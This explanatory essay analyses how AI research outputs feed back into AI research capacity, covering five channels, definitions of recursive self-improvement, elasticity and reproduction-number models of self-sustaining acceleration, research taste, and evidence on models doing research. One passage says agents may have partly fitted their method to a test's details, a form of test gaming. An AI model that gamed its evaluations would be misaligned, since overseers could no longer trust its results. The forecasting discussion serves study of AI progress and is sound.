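# How the results of AI research feed back into the capacity to do AI research

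## What are the channels, and why compare AI research with the natural sciences?

AI research is the search for better ways to build AI systems. Researchers write training programs, gather data, run experiments and decide what to try next, and they can use most of what they produce in further research. A faster training program lets a team run more experiments in a week. A stronger language model can write the code for those experiments and sometimes propose them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI has had feedback loops of this kind for a long time. They say the past year brought signs that AI systems themselves are speeding up the research.

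A channel is a way for a result of AI research to change the inputs to later AI research. The five to consider are more capable models that do research, better training data, algorithmic efficiency, cheaper inference and better infrastructure code. Some may improve the researcher, while others may only make experiments faster, cheaper or more numerous.

### One research cycle

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a language model would learn mathematics sooner if its training began with easy problems and moved on to hard ones. Someone writes the code, and the team tests the idea on a small model, which might take a few hours on a few dozen chips. The score goes up a little. The new ordering may have caused the gain, but it could also be luck, or the easy problems may happen to resemble the test. Deciding which takes judgement and perhaps two more small runs. If the effect holds,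 the team pays for a larger run, because a change that helps small models may do nothing for big ones. If it still helps, the team combines it with many other changes in the recipe for the next model. The company then trains that model, and its staff start to use it in their own work, often before the public can.

Every step requires labour, though the kind varies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that included staff of leading AI companies, distinguishes between the work of research scientists and research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and divide up the computing budget. Engineers write and debug the code, monitor the runs and build datasets. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes nearly the same distinction in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*.

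AI companies use computing power for trial runs (experiment compute), for the final training of the models they release, and, more recently, to run trained models as research workers (inference compute). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and that the final training of released models took only 9.6% of it. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, but also to making synthetic data and training models that were never released. Spending also overstates how much computation experiments use, because chips sit idle while people debug and restart failed jobs. Still, the non-profit laboratory Ai2 reports a similar pattern in its own work, with exploration taking 82% of a training effort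 in some cases. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for inference compute used in research.

They combine human labour, AI labour and experiment compute into one quantity, research effort. How research effort responds to more of one input depends on whether the inputs are complements, so that more of one is of little use without the others, or substitutes, so that one can replace another. A thousand programmers with no chips to test on would achieve little. But researchers good enough to work out on paper what others have to test would need fewer chips.

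### The five channels

The most direct channel is a more capable model that does research work. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one by one, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. A person would normally need two to three days. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of the people who use it. It was perhaps tenfold on that task, but companies choose which cases to describe, and one case is little evidence of uplift over a whole job. A common measure of a model's capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.

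Models also generate and filter training material for later models. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built alone. In these practice settings, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. Companies also use language models on a massive scale to filter training data, which once required human judgement.

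Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with a third of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rose 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, measured by the computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text.

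When inference (running a trained model) gets cheaper, the same budget buys more AI labour. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety for 800 hours in total, which cost roughly $18,000 in compute, or about $22.50 an hour. Whatever part of that was spent on running the agents, rather than on their experiments, falls as inference gets cheaper.

Infrastructure code is the software that runs training, inference and experiments without changing what the model learns. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Speeding up this code is a checkable task, meaning that a program can score the result automatically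 and with little compute, and such tasks suit AI systems well.

Improving algorithmic efficiency reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability, while improving infrastructure code gets the same computation done in less time. They are easy to confuse because both can shorten a training run. Suppose a run needs 10^24 arithmetic operations on a cluster that performs 10^19 useful operations a second. It lasts 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. A better training method might reach the same capability with half the operations, or better infrastructure code might get twice as many useful operations out of the chips each second. Either change would halve the length of the run. The usual measure of their combined effect is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A better method raises algorithmic efficiency, and better infrastructure raises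 training computation if the company uses the time saved to train for longer.

The distinction matters because the hardware sets a known limit on how much infrastructure code can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on a chip. A kernel running at 50% of the speed the hardware allows can become at most twice as fast. Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, which would leave room for a speedup of about three to seven times. The 52-fold speedup does not contradict this, because its starting code left a great deal of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. Algorithmic efficiency has no limit that can be read from a chip's specifications. But gains from better algorithms are hard to separate from gains from faster code.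 The GPT-2 figure of 700, for example, is based on training time, so some of it may come from faster code.

The channels also overlap. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, so a more capable model already leads to better infrastructure. Better data reduces the computation that a given capability requires, and that reduction is then counted as algorithmic efficiency.

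### What AlphaFold does not do

Lessons from the use of AI in biology, chemistry and physics may not apply to AI research, because AI research can improve the systems that carry it out. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Its predictions save biologists a good deal of slow laboratory work, but they make neither the biologists nor AlphaFold better at research. An AI company, by contrast, can use a language model to help develop the model's successor, and if the successor is better at that work, the company can use it to improve the next round of development.

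The contrast between AI research and the natural sciences is less sharp than this suggests. Most technologies arguably feed back into their own development to some degree, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and computers have long helped to design computers. AI research seems unusual in that its product can replace the researcher. How far evidence from other sciences applies to AI research is a separate question.

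Whether that product is a *better* researcher is a separate question. Researcher quality is how much progress a researcher, human or AI, makes from a fixed number of experiments. Experiment throughput is the number of useful experiments completed in a given time. If two teams each run a hundred experiments and one learns twice as much, the teams differ in researcher quality. A team that runs two hundred experiments instead may get further without becoming more skilled. The main part of researcher quality is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue and interpreting the results.

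Some of the five channels raise researcher quality, while others raise only experiment throughput. At first sight, infrastructure code raises only throughput, and a model that picks better experiments raises quality. Algorithmic efficiency may raise both. It lets each trial run use less compute, which raises throughput, but a company can also use the savings in the final training run of a more capable model, which may then have better research taste.

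The distinction may hardly matter in practice. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare, that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that "large-scale research progress is mostly a function of tools and resources." If that is right, automation helps AI research much as it helps a chemistry laboratory, by allowing more trials, and the lessons of the natural sciences carry over fairly well. But Anthropic concedes in the same essay that people are still better at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and spotting dead ends. If those skills are the scarce ones, more trials will help less and less, and a channel that improved those skills would have no counterpart in AlphaFold.

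### From Good to Drexler

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because a better designer may face a harder design problem. If each improvement takes more ingenuity than the last, the process can slow down even as the machines get cleverer. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premise explicit, which is that increases in intelligence have to bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive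 Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reproduces the passage.

Later writers often pictured a single machine modifying itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" of the 2000s, a system whose changes to itself increase its ability to improve, not just its score on some task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest version, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code once it can prove the change is beneficial.

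In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that AI research can be automated without any single system modifying itself. He reasoned that advances in AI will allow the gradual automation of all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. He expected people to keep supplying the fundamental innovations for some time, while the feedback loop tightened.

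Drexler calls this "multi-channel, human-mediated feedback" in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. One of his examples is automatic differentiation. Practitioners once had to work out by hand, for every new type of model, the formulas used to adjust it during training. Software libraries then automated this specialised work, which opened it to many more people. He says that removing all such bottlenecks would be a revolution, though removing any one of them brings only a modest gain.

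Drexler's account fits the AI companies of 2026 far better than the idea of a self-rewriting machine does. It is also compatible with the view, which Toner and colleagues heard from some observers, that AI tools in research are as mundane as the move from machine code to modern programming languages. But it does not settle whether that view is right, because it does not distinguish tools that let people test ideas sooner, as automatic differentiation did, from tools that help them choose better ideas.

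### Recursive self-improvement and self-sustaining acceleration

"Recursive self-improvement" now has at least four meanings. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, lists three: any feedback from models to the improvement of models, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and improvement that runs entirely without people. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, defends an older, narrower meaning, in which an AI rewrites the algorithm it runs on.

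Whether the same work counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In the Axios article *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) relays an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that humans direct. This already counts under the loosest definition, AI that contributes to speeding up AI research, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used in May. It does not count under the definition Anthropic used a month later, which requires a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. It would also not meet the criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which requires a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce a successor that is better at making the next improvement.

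Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress that keeps speeding up while human labour and computing power stay constant. Their test uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that a one per cent change in one input causes. In the simplest version of their model with AI in the loop, three of them decide the matter:

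*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the elasticity of the pace of algorithmic improvement to the efficiency already reached, *b* is its elasticity to the capability of the AI systems that help, and *c* is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. With invented values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the sum *a* + *bc* is 0.8. Each gain then makes the next one come sooner in absolute terms, but not by enough to sustain the percentage growth rate, which falls unless the company adds people or chips. If *b* were 1.2, the sum would be 1.1 and the percentage growth rate would rise without more people or chips, as long as the elasticities held.

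A company can therefore have all five channels open and use AI in every step of its research without self-sustaining acceleration. Even full automation would not guarantee it. Much depends on *b*, which measures how much a more capable AI speeds up discovery. METR calls this the most uncertain relationship in the model.

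## How can a better researcher be told apart from faster experiments?

The elasticity *b* can be high because a stronger model lets a company run more experiments each month, or because it helps the company learn more from the same experiments. To tell which, the company can hold the number and speed of experiments fixed and check whether a stronger model still increases progress. If it does, the company has a better researcher. Otherwise, the gain came only from running more experiments.

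Suppose two comparable teams get the same 100 trial runs and wait equally long for each result, but only one has a new model to advise it. If the advised team makes more progress, it must have picked better experiments or interpreted them better. A model that is only good at writing code could normally help a team finish more runs in the same time, but it would give no advantage here because both teams are limited to 100.

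Choosing experiments and interpreting their results are separate skills. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on research in general, divides research output into throughput, "modelling efficiency" (how much general insight someone draws from a given experiment) and the quality of exploration. Research taste covers the last two, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. Giving both teams the same finished experiments and comparing their conclusions would isolate interpretation.

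The test can't always separate skill from speed. A gifted researcher may learn from a one-hour run what others would need a day-long run to learn. Whether that counts as skill or speed depends on whether the test fixes the number of runs or the chip-hours they use. Skill and speed are also harder to separate over time, because researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out. A team that runs twice as many experiments this year may choose better ones next year. The test therefore works best over a period too short for the extra experiments to improve the team's taste.

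### Throughput multiplied by taste

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the distinction a mathematical form. The project is a forecasting group, and the model simulates how AI might come to automate its own development. It has a simple equation at its centre:

research effort = experiment throughput × research taste

In the model, experiment throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, which are slight complements. Automating coding raises throughput, while automating research taste raises the value of each experiment. The fixed-experiments test amounts to holding throughput constant and checking whether research effort changes.

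The model assumes that human taste follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. The median researcher's taste is set to 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a thousand, has a taste of about 3.7. That percentile lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. Roughly one researcher in six would then have at least 1.5 times the median taste.

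A team of median researchers that completes 100 experiments a month has a research effort of 100 × 1 = 100. If everyone on the team acquired the taste of the best researcher in a thousand, its research effort would be 100 × 3.7 = 370 with the same number of experiments. The team would make progress 3.7 times as fast, which a median team could match only by running 370 experiments a month.

The multiplier applies to the pace of progress at a given level of algorithmic efficiency, and the pace changes as efficiency rises. The model computes it as

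pace of improvement = research effort × *S*^(1 − *β*)

where *S* is algorithmic efficiency and *β* measures how quickly further gains get harder. If *β* is 1, a median team that would have doubled efficiency in a year can reach 4.7 times the starting level with the better taste. That is about 2.2 doublings instead of one, well short of 3.7.

The figure of 3.7 is uncertain. It was the median estimate of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, he raised it to 4 in response to a forthcoming evaluation of research taste. His co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead put it at 4 and 4.35. The developers have compared the lognormal shape with a survey of researchers, but only twelve people answered. AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

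The model places AI systems on the same scale as human researchers. Each doubling of effective compute moves an AI up by a fixed number of standard deviations, which multiplies its taste by a fixed factor. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast AI taste improves with effective compute is about 30% higher than Lifland's, even after Lifland raised his own by about a tenth. The scale also extends well beyond any human. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median taste, before applying the model's limits on taste. It is hard to know what a researcher 45 times as good as the median would do differently, or whether good enough experiments exist for such a researcher to choose.

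The model also assumes that AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, and that a company's taste is the average after those replacements. With the distribution above, an AI exactly as good as the median researcher would raise that average by only about 12%, because it replaces only the weaker half of the staff, most of whom are not far below the median. An AI at 3.7 would raise the average about 3.4-fold. Averaging probably underrates the few people who set a laboratory's direction, because their taste affects everyone else's experiments.

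AI taste rises with effective compute, so better algorithms improve the AI that searches for further improvements. Suppose that taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, *S*, while throughput and training compute stay constant. Taste is then proportional to *S*^*m*, and the pace of improvement to *S*^(1 − *β* + *m*). The percentage growth rate is this pace divided by *S*, so it is proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*). As efficiency rises, the growth rate rises if *m* is greater than *β* and falls if *m* is smaller. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by 7% when *m* is 0.6 and lower it by 7% when *m* is 0.4.

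AI Futures Project calls the case where *m* exceeds *β* a "taste-only singularity", because better taste speeds up progress without extra compute or better coding. Lifland's 2025 parameter values gave it a probability of 38%. The project expects that if AI ever speeds up its own improvement without more compute, taste will be the main driver. The August update makes very fast versions of this less likely because it includes a delay that the earlier model ignored: a new algorithm can't improve an AI's taste until someone has trained a model with it.

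### How the elasticities combine

The condition *a* + *b* × *c* > 1 comes from similar reasoning, but with general capability in place of the taste used in the AI Futures Model. Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a graph. Each node is a quantity, such as algorithmic efficiency or AI capability. An arrow from one node to another means that the first quantity helps produce the second, and the strength of the arrow is an elasticity.

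The baseline graph has two routes from existing efficiency to new improvements. The direct route has elasticity *a*, which reflects whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. In the other route, better algorithms produce a more capable model (elasticity *c*), which then finds improvements faster (elasticity *b*).

A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency affects the pace of new improvements through both routes. It raises capability by *c* per cent, and each per cent of capability raises the pace by *b* per cent, so this route adds *b* × *c* per cent. The strength of a loop is therefore the product of the elasticities along it. The direct route adds another *a* per cent. Small percentage changes can be added together, so the pace rises by *a* + *bc* per cent in total.

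Growth accelerates only if the pace of improvement rises by a larger percentage than efficiency. Efficiency rose by 1%, so the growth rate changes by *a* + *bc* − 1 per cent, which is positive only when *a* + *bc* is above 1. At exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. The taste-only singularity is a special case in which the direct elasticity is 1 − *β* and the strength of the loop through taste is *m*.

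Cunningham and colleagues set *c* to about 6.5, based on the relation between training compute and the ECI. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. In these units, *b* is roughly the fraction by which one more ECI point speeds up discovery. The table uses their value of *c* with invented values for *a* and *b*, and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

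| | Weaker feedback | Stronger feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct elasticity *a* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Elasticity *b* | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| *a* + *b* × 6.5 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Months for the first four doublings | 12, 13.3, 14.8, 16.4 | 12, 11.6, 11.3, 10.9 |
| Years for ten doublings | 16.7 | 8.7 |

The two cases differ only in whether one more ECI point speeds up discovery by about 10% or about 13%, and the boundary between them is 12.3%. An error of a few percentage points in measuring *b* could therefore reverse the conclusion, and AI companies hold the best data on it. The two paths are also hard to tell apart at first, because they are less than three months apart after two doublings.

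The verdict also applies only to the elasticities at a given time. If those in the right-hand column never changed, efficiency would become infinite after about 33 years, so they would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the sum exceeds 1 for a while and then falls back.

### What a single capability number hides

We can't tell from *b* why a more capable model speeds up discovery. Suppose *b* is 0.13 at two companies. At the first, better models write code faster, so the company runs more experiments. At the second, better models choose better experiments, and the number of experiments stays the same. The sum is 1.05 for both companies, but only the second would pass the fixed-experiments test.

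The equation from the AI Futures Model defines research effort as throughput multiplied by taste. If the pace of improvement is proportional to research effort, *b* is the sum of the elasticities of throughput and taste with respect to capability, because the percentage changes of multiplied quantities add. The fixed-experiments test measures only the taste elasticity.

The split affects what happens later. Suppose both companies run out of chips for trial runs, so faster coding no longer produces more experiments. The sum stays at 1.05 at the company that relied on taste, but drops to 0.2 at the company that relied on throughput, because *b* falls to zero there. A company with 0.03 from throughput and 0.10 from taste would end up at 0.85, where growth fades. Taste may also have a ceiling, but nobody knows where it is.

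So speed alone can create a feedback loop, even if nobody gets better at choosing experiments. A model that writes faster training code lets its developers run more trials, some of those trials lead to a better model, and the better model writes even faster code. The loop can even be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, as long as better models keep increasing the number of trials developers can run.

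Usually a limit stops it, such as the hardware ceiling on kernels. Cunningham and colleagues describe another limit, which applies even when the thing AI improves has no ceiling of its own. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold efficiency gain in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and a hundredfold gain cuts it to 50.5. Because the other process still uses 50 units, overall efficiency can never quite double, however much AI improves its half.

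The ECI also does not clearly separate capabilities that help find better algorithms from those that are useful elsewhere, and only the first kind contributes to the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow that progress might accelerate only in narrow, easily checked skills such as optimising code. They leave modelling research taste to future work, though they already list a lack of taste as one reason *b* might fall.

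METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deliberately does not separate taste from coding, and has no separate term for how much anyone learns from an experiment. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It tracks the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and people work only on the rest. When AI can do half the tasks, each hour of human work accomplishes twice as much, and at 99% it accomplishes a hundred times as much.

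Even so, most of its simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Algorithmic efficiency grows very fast in them but more slowly than an exponential, so the acceleration is not self-sustaining. Much of the increase in output comes from growing supplies of computing power and human labour. A company could therefore see enormous progress without any separate improvement in taste. Because of the simplification, the model cannot address what happens after AI matches human researchers. METR notes that progress from that point could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

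Coding and taste could also be treated as one skill. A programmer who decides which bug to look for first is choosing a small experiment, and METR's note treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding. If that is right, the AI Futures Model separates two parts of a single spectrum, and progress in coding should bring some improvement in taste. The fixed-experiments test works either way, since it measures what a researcher achieves, whichever skill is responsible.

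### Counting work instead of experiments

*From Grind to Grasp* defines *recursive gain* by comparing a system with the successor it helped to produce. The gain is positive if the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources and information. Suppose model A helps to build model B, which scores five ECI points higher, and this takes 1,000 units of work. The gain is positive if B can help to build a model five points better than B with fewer than 1,000 units. Repeating the step from A to B with less work is not enough.

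This is a harder standard than the fixed-experiments test, where both teams start from the same place. The successor starts from a higher level, where the easy ideas may already have been found. If B gets 20% more progress than A from the same experiments, but the next five points are 50% harder to gain, the next step takes 1,250 units instead of 1,000. The recursive gain is then negative, even though B is the better researcher.

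A small example in the paper shows that recursive gain does not require anything like human insight. A program looks for words in an unsorted catalogue. Each time it searches, it divides the entries into groups and keeps the groups, so later searches have less to go through. Every round makes more words quick to find and takes less work than the one before. Undoing the first division made in a round removes this reduction from the next round, which confirms that the program's own earlier work caused it.

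AI research is harder to score because people and machines both do the work. *From Grind to Grasp* recommends counting the two separately. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 researcher-hours and 1 million chip-hours, and the next takes 400 researcher-hours and 3 million chip-hours. A laboratory that can supply 100 researcher-hours and 500,000 chip-hours a day needs at least ten days for the first improvement and six for the second. Progress has sped up and human work per improvement has fallen, but machine work has tripled. Whether this shows a recursive gain depends on whether we count human work, machine work or both.

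How to classify infrastructure code also depends on the unit of work. Running on faster code saves the successor chip-hours but not arithmetic operations. A comparison meant to distinguish a better researcher from faster experiments should therefore count operations or completed experiments rather than time.

### Improvements that spread between developers

All these measures treat a single developer as a closed system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) extends the analysis to a whole field. It starts from a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number is the research productivity that an improvement feeds back, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

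The loop condition takes the same form after a little rearrangement. As long as *a* is below 1, *a* + *bc* > 1 is equivalent to

*bc* / (1 − *a*) > 1

and the two columns of the table become 0.81 and 1.06.

In Burtsev's basic model, more chips, money or researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because they speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. He is describing throughput that comes from outside the loop, such as chips bought with investors' money. Throughput that rises because the AI got better is part of the feedback, so it can push the reproduction number above 1.

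The reproduction number also includes only gains that survive the whole development process. A good idea from an AI contributes nothing if it doesn't get through testing or never makes it into the next training run. Feedback also takes time. With a reproduction number of 1.15 and a development cycle of one year, the effect of an improvement would take about five years to double, however many experiments the company ran in the meantime.

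Burtsev's main result about fields is that shared improvements can make a field self-amplifying when no single developer is. For example, two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7. If they share nothing, an improvement worth 1 unit to one laboratory returns 0.7 units there in the next cycle, then 0.49, and fades. If each unit of improvement at either laboratory also brings 0.4 units to the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, the total grows. It is 1.1 units after one cycle (0.7 at the original laboratory and 0.4 at the other), 1.21 after two and 1.33 after three.

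When there are more developers and the transfers between them are unequal, the calculation uses a matrix whose entries measure how much each developer's improvements raise productivity at each of the others. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the growth factor per cycle, replaces the single reproduction number. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, every competing bloc of countries is below 1 on its own, but transfers between the leading blocs raise the combined figure to about 1.15.

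He chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured the real ones. In another of his scenarios, open exchange between developers gives the shortest interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, 2.8 years compared with 4.4 for the competing blocs, even though its developers put in a third less effort. But he also gives the open field a feedback delay half as long, so openness may not fully explain the shorter interval. Transfers are probably also worth less than they seem when both laboratories would soon have found the same thing independently. Leading AI companies tend to work on similar problems, and they keep many of their results secret.

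Even modest spillovers between companies would complicate measurement. A company that tests its own models on its own experiments might find a reproduction number of 0.8 and conclude that its feedback is fading. It would miss any effect its discoveries have on competitors' research, and it could mistake what it learns from competitors for the skill of its own researchers.

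## Do more capable models do better research?

A new model can write better code than its predecessor without choosing better experiments. Research involves choosing a question, designing a test, carrying it out and judging the result, and models have improved more at some of these than at others. They already outperform skilled people at carrying out some well-defined experiments. They have come closer to human performance at designing tests and judging results but still tend to fall short, and there is very little evidence on how well they choose questions.

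### Carrying out an experiment

Anthropic says a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup on the code-speedup test, where Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold. Models have also become good at reproducing published results. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark that gives them a paper's code and data for this task, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

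For longer work, the usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series for METR in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

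A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about two and thirty minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for the models. Getting from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than getting from thirty minutes to five hours. About two thirds of the doublings in time horizon between Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7 fell in the easier range. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, so later growth in time horizon is a more reliable measure of progress.

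Another weakness is that nobody knows exactly how long people need for each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. The problem could be bigger if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, because that could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

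The growth is probably real, then, but working unattended for longer mainly adds to experiment throughput.

### Choosing the next step

The most direct published evidence on research decisions comes from Anthropic. It studied real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

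Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, chance alone could move each figure by about eight percentage points either way. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

This comes fairly close to the fixed-experiments test. The model only proposes a step, which a judge compares with another, so it cannot win by running more trials. But the judge had to guess where the model's suggestions would have led, because nobody carried them out.

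Anthropic chose moments when the human decision had gone badly, and a sensible alternative has a good chance of beating a bad decision. So the 64% also does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

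Suppose Mythos Preview would beat the researcher on 64% of detours and 20% of other decisions, and that one research decision in five is a detour. It would then beat the researcher on about 29% of all decisions. It would win more than half only if more than two thirds of the decisions were detours.

A model that loses most comparisons can still be a useful adviser. In this example, a researcher who always recognised the better of two suggestions would improve 29% of decisions by asking the model and make none worse. But recognising the better suggestion takes research taste, and the judge in Anthropic's test judged with hindsight. A researcher who often mistook a confidently stated bad idea for a good one might make better decisions without the model.

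Hindsight also complicates the measurement, because some detours were probably reasonable bets that failed. If bad data causes nine out of ten training crashes, checking the data is right even when the cause turns out to be something else. A judge who knows the outcome may credit a model for guessing the unlikely cause. This matters less for comparisons between models, since they all faced the same moments, and Anthropic itself treats the rise over time as the informative part.

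Choosing the next step in an investigation is also easier than choosing what to investigate. A researcher who asks why a run keeps crashing knows that the question matters and will know when it has been answered, but someone who decides what a team should work on for the next year doesn't know either of these things. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas than they can pursue, which makes choosing among ideas more important than producing them.

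### Designing an investigation

In the safety project that cost roughly $18,000 in compute, Anthropic's agents designed every experiment themselves. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor for the score was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in a week, and the agents closed 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

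That result is striking, but it does not show that the agents were better researchers. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, while the agents put in 800, working in parallel and sharing their findings. The agents' advantage may have come partly from good ideas and partly from trying many more things, and we cannot separate the two from the published figures. Their method also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This could mean that the agents had partly fitted it to the details of the test, though many human ideas also fail at larger scale.

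People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is a large part of designing an investigation. A good score lets an agent work by trial and error, but without one the agent has to work out what would count as an answer.

METR's November update includes a task of this harder kind, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a reasonable stand-in for experimental design, because someone who designs an evaluation has to decide what to measure and how to stop a model from scoring well for the wrong reasons. No automatic check can determine whether the evaluation is worth using. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

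However, Newsroom America also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Since no design was useful, the bar is probably lower than what METR would need for its own work. The improvement over the year seems more trustworthy than the exact level. But even the improvement is hard to track, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks without an automatic check.

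Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and they require a model to find the relevant background, use tools and handle the messiness of a real assignment. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to automate his job, in February 2026, AI failed all of his tasks. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a detailed marking scheme.

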